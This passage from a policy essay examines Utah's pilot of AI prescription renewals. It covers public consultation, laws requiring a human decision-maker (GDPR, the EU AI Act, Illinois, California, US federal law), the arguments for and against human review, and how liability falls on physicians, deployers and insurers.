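5. If there is time, the researchers try to reach a relative who can object. They inform the patient or family as soon as they can, and either can end the patient's participation.
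6. Afterwards, they publish the results and describe who took part.

Researchers have held public meetings, run telephone surveys and offered bracelets to people who want to opt out in advance. A community's approval does not count as consent on anyone's behalf. If the community objects, the review board has to weigh the objections and can demand changes or refuse permission, but the trial does not automatically stop.

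A patient who wants more blood-pressure tablets can answer for herself, so this exception to consent does not justify a clinic in skipping hers. A handover could still borrow the exception's order of events and the independent body in the middle. In Utah, by contrast, the office that negotiates with the company also decides how much weight to give its critics.

If a review board refuses a trial, the regulation also requires the sponsor to promptly tell the FDA and any other board reviewing a substantially equivalent study. A similar rule for AI is worth adopting because it would make it harder for a vendor to take a rejected plan to another state without mentioning the rejection.

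### What citizens' juries decided

Community meetings tend to attract people who already have strong opinions. Organizers of a citizens' jury try to avoid this by selecting a small group that resembles the wider population. The jurors hear from experts, question them, discuss the problem among themselves and give recommendations with reasons.

For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two 18-member British juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, to choose between more accurate systems and systems that could better explain their answers. The jurors put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys for transplant. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

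These verdicts show that the results of a consultation in one sector may not apply in another. A health service could reasonably cite them to support an accurate but opaque diagnostic tool, but a welfare office could not. They also show that laypeople can weigh the kind of trade-off a gate involves if someone takes the time to explain it.

An Australian jury considered the broader question of when, if ever, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) report the outcome in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* The organisers sent random invitations and chose 30 adults to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, ancestry, education and place of residence. In 2023, the jurors worked online for 15 days and met in Sydney for three. They had a handbook and recorded talks by four experts, whom they could question.

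The jurors made recommendations for the use of AI in health care rather than rejecting it. Their leading recommendation was an overarching, independently governed charter. Nine further groups of recommendations covered matters such as fairness, patients' rights and choices, clinicians' training, data, and the evaluation of AI systems.

Most of this is too general for deciding whether a system should pass a particular gate. Utah could not use "evaluate the system properly" to decide whether 250 prescriptions are enough. A jury on AI renewals would need a narrower question, such as how many patients it is acceptable to keep waiting for a physician in order to prevent one serious error. Its answer would depend partly on which experts the organisers invited, so the vendor should not choose them. Eighteen days is also a lot to ask of people each time a drug moves to the next phase.

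### Does consultation change anything?

Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser on citizen participation in urban programmes, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give people. In her ranking, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), consultation is the fourth rung, which she classed as tokenism along with the third and fifth. Officials who consult people can truthfully say that they listened, then do what they had planned. On the fifth rung, placation, officials let a few chosen people advise them but keep the right to decide. Real power begins at the sixth, partnership, where the two sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone.

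Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) made a similar case about AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warning of "participation-washing", in which a developer uses brief consultations to make a system look legitimate. The people consulted may give their time and knowledge for little or no pay, without gaining lasting influence over the system. On this view, a workshop with 12 patients could leave them worse off than no workshop, because the deployer can claim their support.

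Utah's experience partly supports this. The medical board could not get the pilot suspended, and in April the state offered it little more than a chance to give feedback. By October, the board had a working group and had chosen a physician to oversee Nolla's reviews. It got further than most patients could because it has an official role, expert members and press attention. A patient group with none of these would probably have received only an acknowledgement.

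The best answer to Arnstein is to make consultation part of the gate. The system could not advance until the deployer had published what people asked for, what it changed, and why it rejected the rest. An independent body could also be allowed to delay the advance once, for perhaps 60 days, if those reasons were poor. Green's proposal for government algorithms is based on the same idea.

Delaying the next phase has drawbacks, particularly for patients who have no physician, but it does much less harm than suspending the service. While Doctronic stays in phase one, patients can still get renewals with the physician approval that the state cited when it refused to suspend the pilot. This is a good reason to give the board and patients a real say before physician approval ends.

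### What to ask at each gate

For an invented clinic that hands over blood-pressure renewals in stages, the questions might look like this:

| Before the clinic starts | Whom to ask | Main questions | What the clinic must do with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Patients, including some who avoid online services | May the software read records before it can help anyone? | Publish which records it reads and let patients object |
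| Prospective review | Patients, reviewing physicians, pharmacists | Which cases must always go to a person? How many serious errors are too many? | Fix the exclusions and the pass mark before any results arrive |
| Retrospective review | The same people, plus the medical board | Do the disagreements reveal a danger nobody expected? How soon must a physician read each case? | Answer objections publicly and set a deadline for review |
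| Sampling audits | The same people, plus patients who complained or declined | Can patients still reach a physician at the same price? What should bring full review back? | Write the rollback triggers and keep enough staff to act on them |
| Restored autonomy after a rollback | Patients affected by the failure, and the staff who took the work back | Does the explanation account for what they saw? | Test the points they raise before restoring control |

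The clinic has to ask patients about the pass mark before it knows how well its software performed. Once it knows that the software agreed with physicians in 96% of cases, it will be tempted to suggest a pass mark that the software has already met, such as 95%.

Consulting only current users would bias the answers, because people who disliked the software may have left. The clinic should also look for patients who declined the software and patients who do not speak English well, and pay them for their time. An outside group, such as a patients' association, could choose the panel so that the clinic cannot fill it with enthusiasts. Pharmacists and reviewing physicians should at first meet separately from patients, who may hesitate to contradict their own doctors.

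The clinic doesn't need to consult anyone before returning to closer review. If patients are being harmed, it should do so immediately and leave any questions until afterward.

Utah would have to limit its meetings, because each of Doctronic's medication groups moves to the next stage separately. One jury could settle the general terms, such as how to weigh delay against error. A smaller panel drawn from that jury could then meet before each group advances and spend most of its time on the drugs that can do the most harm. For example, it might spend an afternoon on blood thinners and ten minutes on allergy sprays.

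## Must a human keep the final decision, and who is responsible for it?

The law requires a person to make the final decision only in some places and for some decisions. Illinois requires it for therapy and California for an insurer's refusal of care, while EU law allows some fully automated decisions if the person affected can have a human review them. Where no law settles the question, the case for keeping a person depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. People can remain responsible for decisions they no longer control, so a physician can be blamed for a prescription she never read.

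### When Europe treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or has the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore let software reject applicants, as long as a person will reconsider the decision.

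The rules are stricter for health data, and a fully automated decision based on it needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European clinic that let software renew blood-pressure prescriptions by itself would probably have to get each patient's explicit consent first.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee merely clicks "approve", the decision still counts as "solely" automated. The employee must have the authority and competence to change it.

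In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to companies that supply scores for others to use. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score asked the agency what the score was based on. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender doesn't know how the score was produced and the agency could say it had made no decision.

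The ruling was about credit scores, but its reasoning could apply to a language model that recommends refusing a welfare claim. If officials follow the recommendation in 99% of cases, a European court might find that the model's output was itself the decision. A high agreement rate could therefore count against a deployer, even though a vendor would present the same figure at a gate as proof that its system is ready for more control. The figure alone would not prove that the officials had given up control, because officials who read every file carefully might also agree with a good system 99% of the time.

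Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it calls for those people to stay aware of automation bias. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, however, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

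These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main general EU rule on significant decisions made without human involvement.

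### Therapy in Illinois, refusals of care in California

Illinois has gone further than the EU on therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They can use AI for administrative work and tasks such as preparing notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that a model drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

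Stade and colleagues propose three stages for AI therapy, which are assistive, collaborative and fully autonomous. The Illinois law allows the assistive stage and prohibits the fully autonomous one. It allows only part of the collaborative stage, since a therapist may edit a model's drafts but may not merely watch while a chatbot talks to her client. Software that comments on a homework worksheet while the patient fills it in would probably be illegal too, even if its comments were excellent. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a person in distress may still find a chatbot that no therapist is responsible for.

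California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances.

The ban covers only decisions that go against the patient, so insurers can apparently still approve care automatically. This makes sense for insurance because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. In prescribing, a wrong approval is usually the greater danger. A prescribing rule modelled on California's would let software refuse a renewal and pass it to a physician, but would require a person to approve it. Utah's later phases do the reverse, letting software approve renewals without a person.

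A rule that assigns the decision to a physician can still fail if she barely reviews the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that physicians at Cigna, a large insurer, had used software to help deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. SB 1120 specifies what the physician must consider but sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would need the insurer's logs to prove that she had not considered any of it.

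### Does US federal law let software prescribe?

Whether a human must keep the final decision is unsettled. Federal law requires a prescriber, described as a "practitioner licensed by law", to authorise a refill. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote a paper in the New England Journal of Medicine on Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, reads this as meaning a licensed human. In Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, she says that the pilot "might be a violation" and that the FDA has taken no action on it.

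One possible answer comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which says a licensed physician approves every refill, either directly or through "the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". On this view, the software is like a nurse who follows a physician's standing order. But the office's agreement with Doctronic lets the company use its AI to "authorize the renewal" of a prescription, which makes it hard to maintain that the physician is the one authorising it. Eric Bressman, who supports licensing clinical AI, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license".

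The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI count as a practitioner if a state statute authorised it and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the technology, according to MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs*. The bill is worded as a clarification, so its supporters need not concede that AI prescribing is illegal now. It may not help Doctronic, whose tool, according to Gerke, does not appear to have been through FDA review.

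The other federal question is whether the software is a medical device. Gerke and her co-authors, quoted by Public Citizen, wrote that it "should probably be considered a device". A commentary published by Penn LDI reaches the same conclusion from the FDA's guidance. Doctronic's executives consider the system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

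Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device, but the exemption is meant for tools whose reasoning a health professional can check. The exemption is harder to claim when no professional reads the renewal before it goes out, so the argument that the system is a device gets stronger with each phase of the handover.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* quotes Marty Makary, speaking as FDA commissioner, as saying that the agency was there to promote AI and "get out of the way". But the FDA can change its mind, and its inaction does not bind a court, so an injured patient's lawyer could still argue that the prescription was unlawful.

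### The case for keeping a person

In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue against handing tasks over to language models completely. They want developers to build "human-agent systems", in which a person supplies missing information, corrects the agent's work and takes over when the stakes are high. They give three main reasons: models invent facts, models misread vague instructions, and it is hard to say who is accountable when an autonomous agent does harm.

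The first reason depends on the person noticing what the model invented. Trials of human review give only limited support for that. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person to a system that outperformed her usually made the results worse. Zou and colleagues themselves complain that evaluations often ignore the burden on the human partner. Their position paper illustrates its case with examples from finance, healthcare and software but does not test it.

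Their point about vague instructions is stronger. If a patient asks for "the same as last time" and her last two prescriptions differ, the system should ask her which one she means. But the patient can clear that up herself, so the ambiguity doesn't show that a physician has to approve the result.

Accountability is the most common argument for keeping a human in charge of the final decision. One version is that a physician who must answer for a decision will take more care over it, which is plausible if she has the time and power to act on her worries. The other is that somebody must be answerable. Zou and colleagues write that the human supervisor "can often be designated the responsible party", which simplifies the law. Designating anyone would simplify it just as much, but the designation is fair only if that person could have prevented the harm.

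Unusual cases are a better reason to keep a human involved. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, describes a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it. A fixed rule can send every patient with a rash to a physician, but it can't cover remarks that nobody anticipated.

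Models can also find what people overlook. In FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Jim Hotaling, a surgeon and the chief innovation officer at University of Utah Health, described an AI tool that searched a young patient's long record and found that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling confirmed this with the patient, who then received treatment for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem. The case is a stronger argument for having a clinician who talks to patients than for having one who signs drafts.

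Critics also fear that patients with an addiction could manipulate the system to get drugs a physician would refuse, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Utah has greatly reduced that risk by excluding controlled substances. A patient could still hide a side effect to avoid a delay, but she could also do that with a physician.

The argument from dignity does not depend on error rates. Someone who is about to lose her benefits or her freedom can reasonably want to face a person who understands what the loss means and could be persuaded to change course. This matters most when an authority decides against somebody who cannot opt out, and much less when a patient asks for a prescription renewal and gets it. Some patients may even prefer not to discuss their antidepressants with a stranger. Human review also does nothing for dignity when it is cursory,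 as when a physician spends 1.2 seconds on a refusal.

The last argument for keeping the decision with a human is that if a system fails and nobody remembers how to do the work, the deployer can't take it back. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health told KPCW that the systems for training new clinicians had not grown fast enough to replace those who will retire, and called AI a "bridge" from an old model of care to a new one. AI could make the shortage worse if it takes the routine cases that trainees would have learned from. But a clinic can preserve skills by having people handle a share of the cases, so this argument doesn't require them to decide every case.

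Opponents also worry that small steps will lead to larger ones. John Whyte of the American Medical Association asked in June whether diagnostic tests would follow prescriptions, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Less than four months later, Utah announced that Nolla Health's system could diagnose acne and choose the first treatment. Whyte was right that AI's role would expand, although the state negotiated a separate agreement for that expansion, with its own limits.

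### The case for letting go

People who want software to decide alone usually cite the shortage of professionals first. Reason presents Doctronic's service as affordable care that the medical establishment is resisting. In the proposal attached to its agreement with Utah, Doctronic says that rural areas typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents. It also cites an estimate that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed cost the United States $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct healthcare spending.

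Automatic renewals could recover only part of that. Gerke and her co-authors point out that people also stop taking medicines because of the price, side effects or a complicated regimen, or because they don't understand the treatment (Technology Networks).

The shortage is also a better argument for AI drafts than for removing the physician. At two minutes per renewal, a physician who spends 1,600 hours a year on review can read 48,000 drafts. That is enough for 12,000 patients if each takes one drug and renews it four times a year, or 4,000 if each takes three drugs. The state would need more reviewers as the service grew, and some patients would still wait overnight. But the reviewing physician can live anywhere in Utah, so a county's lack of physicians does not by itself require a system without review.

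Therapy is different because much of the work is the conversation. If a patient talks to a chatbot for an hour a day, a therapist can't approve its replies in two minutes, and reviewing them all would use up most of the time the chatbot was meant to save. That makes the argument from access stronger for therapy. But failures in therapy are also harder to detect than a wrong dose, and some patients are at risk of suicide. The shortage of therapists justifies looking for safe ways to use AI, but it isn't evidence that a particular chatbot is safe.

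The other main argument is that review can add more errors than it removes. As the earlier calculation showed, this happens when the system is already very accurate and the reviewer sometimes changes correct answers. If a clinic found this in its own renewals, and the errors were about equally serious, it would be hard to justify keeping a physician's approval to reassure patients, because it would leave them slightly worse off.

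Before removing her, though, the clinic should check whether better-designed review would do more good. It could also limit her to the cases where she helps, since a physician who adds errors to routine renewals may still be the best person to handle a patient with kidney disease.

### How severity and reversibility change the answer

The arguments look different when applied to particular decisions:

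| Decision | What a serious mistake could do | Can anyone undo it? | Should a person decide each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew an allergy spray | Delay attention to a new symptom | Usually | No, once the system has passed its tests |
| Renew a blood thinner | Cause severe bleeding, or a stroke if the patient goes without | Often not | Yes, until there is very strong evidence that review adds nothing |
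| Comment on therapy homework | Miss a sign of suicidal thoughts | Not if the patient dies | Not every comment, but a person must promptly see any sign of danger |
| Refuse a welfare claim | Leave someone without rent money | The money can be repaid, but an eviction may be permanent | Yes for refusals, while clear approvals could be automatic |
| Issue a binding arbitration award | Make the wrong party pay | Rarely | Yes, unless both sides freely choose otherwise |

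The allergy spray example shows that a permanent rule requiring a human to make every prescribing decision would be too broad. A physician doesn't have to read each request for there to be accountability, because the company can take responsibility for the service. Dignity is hardly at stake either. A patient may occasionally mistake a more serious condition for an allergy, but an occasional delay in noticing this may be acceptable given that thousands of people can use the service at any hour.

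With a blood thinner, the same rare oversight can kill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use when the harm is greater and harder to undo, but that "Nothing is excluded forever". This seems right for prescribing. If very large tests showed that patients did better without the physician's approval, insisting on it would cause avoidable strokes. Showing this would require far more evidence than Utah has collected, because it takes a great many error-free cases to establish that serious errors are rare.

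Better evidence would not settle the welfare refusal in the same way. Even if software made fewer mistakes than officials, the claimant could still object that a public authority had cut off her income without anyone considering what she had to say. The human role here should be permanent, though an official need not sign every letter. An official could decide all refusals, or the agency could give every refused claimant a prompt hearing and keep paying her until then. A hearing after the payments stop would be a poor substitute, because she could be evicted before it takes place.

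Whether a prescription needs a person's involvement can also depend on the patient. A lisinopril prescription, for example, needs it when the patient is pregnant. The state would therefore do better to decide which patients need a person involved than to set one rule for all blood-pressure drugs.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the patient with eight lisinopril tablets left is pregnant and does not know that this matters. The software does not check for pregnancy, the prescription is renewed, and the drug injures the foetus. Who is responsible depends partly on the stage the handover from human to software has reached.

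If a physician approved the renewal beforehand, she may well be at fault, because she could have asked about pregnancy. A court in a malpractice case generally asks whether the physician took the care that a reasonably competent physician would have taken. But if her employer gave her two minutes and a summary that left the question of pregnancy out, the employer shares the fault. Even employers who did nothing wrong usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, although this is less certain for physicians who work as contractors.

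Once the software sends renewals by itself, a physician's name may still be on a prescription she has not seen. It is fairer to judge her on whether she acted reasonably in lending her name to the system than on whether she read this patient's answers carefully. That depends on what she knew about the system's tests and whether she could change its rules. If she could have added a pregnancy question and did not, she bears some responsibility for every patient it would have protected, but her name is little more than a formality if the company would have ignored her.

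As control moves to the system, most of the responsibility should move to the deployer, because it chose the software, the drug list, the staffing and the end date for review, and it collects the savings. The deployer can also prevent all bad renewals of the same kind, while an individual physician can only prevent them one at a time.

The developer may know about weaknesses that a clinic could not discover on its own. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Developers can also use contracts to shift losses to their customers. Public Citizen, citing Michelle Mello, warns that some AI vendors reserve broad protections for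 themselves while patients struggle to obtain the records they need to find out what happened.

Doctronic is both developer and deployer, so an injured patient in Utah has one obvious company to sue. If a clinic rented a renewal system, it might blame the vendor, and the vendor might blame the company whose language model it had used. The patient should be able to claim from the clinic and leave the companies to divide the cost.

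An insurer can influence how many mistakes occur by refusing to cover a system that has not been tested, or by charging less if the clinic keeps a physician for dangerous drugs. It also faces the risk that one faulty update will injure many patients in the same week, which is less common with human physicians because their mistakes are mostly separate. Many American physicians have policies that pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If an update injured ten patients and each was owed $500,000, such a policy would leave $2 million of the $5 million total unpaid.

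The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* concludes that malpractice rules for AI are not fully settled and advises clinicians to assess their own exposure. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, asked in June who would be liable if a refill harmed a patient (Reason).

### The moral crumple zone

The named physician risks becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares a person who works with an automated system to the part of a car that is designed to crush in a collision to protect the driver. The person instead protects the technology and its makers, because the blame for a failure falls on the nearest person, who had little control over it.

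One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them little practice at that kind of flying and little time to understand the problem.

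The idea does not excuse everyone who works beside a machine. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but a fair account also has to include Uber's decisions to give one person a long, monotonous monitoring job and to disable the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving.

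Elish's idea also shows the problem with appointing a human supervisor mainly to simplify accountability. The public gets someone to blame, and the company has less reason to fix problems like the light in the control room.

### Do Utah's terms protect the named physician?

Utah's liability terms reduce the crumple zone problem but do not remove it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, every prescription is issued under the licence and national identification number of an overseeing physician, who is the "prescriber of record". Companies must carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or insure themselves. They may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of service, and patients keep their usual legal remedies.

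The insurance rule is the most useful of these terms, because a right to sue a start-up is worth little if the start-up has no money. It would be more useful if the office published a minimum amount of coverage. Letting companies insure themselves is a weakness, since a serious failure could produce large claims and bankrupt the company at the same time. Self-insurance also removes the outside insurer, which would have its own reasons to check the system.

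Under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline the named physician, provided she does not deal directly with patients or other healthcare providers. The promise is fair to someone who never saw the case, but it is harder to reconcile with the office's public statement that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

The condition could also discourage the physician from getting involved. Read literally, it protects her if she does nothing, but may not if she phones a patient about a worrying answer or takes a pharmacist's call. Ordinary standards should apply to what she says on the phone, but the agreement should state that asking a question does not make her responsible for everything the system did before she called. A physician who reviews renewals in phase one does more than lend her name, so she may be more exposed to discipline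 than a colleague in phase three who reads nothing.

The division's promise also covers only discipline by Utah. Holland & Knight notes that these agreements do not shield clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care. A patient could still sue the physician whose name is on the bottle. If an insurer paid a settlement on her behalf, it would generally have to report the payment to a national database that hospitals check when they hire, so a prescription that software wrote could leave a mark on her record even if she lost no money.

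The state carries little of the risk. Its office decides when physicians can stop reviewing renewals before they are issued, but Doctronic agrees to hold the office and the division harmless from claims that arise from the company's work. Governments often ask for such terms, and the company should pay for its own errors. But the officials who approve lighter review will not pay if they approve it too early, so they should at least publish their reasons before the change takes effect.

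Utah officials seem to know that the first agreement left questions open. Slides from the State of Utah list changes to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability", and officials told FOX 13 that August AI's newer pilot has clearer liability provisions. Clearer wording helps, but the physician also needs authority to match her responsibility. She should see the audit results, be able to change the protocol and stop renewals under her name, and have a limit on how many prescriptions are issued under her name. The company should agree in writing to defend her and pay any claim arising from a renewal she did not review. A physician who cannot get these terms would be wise not to let the company use her name.
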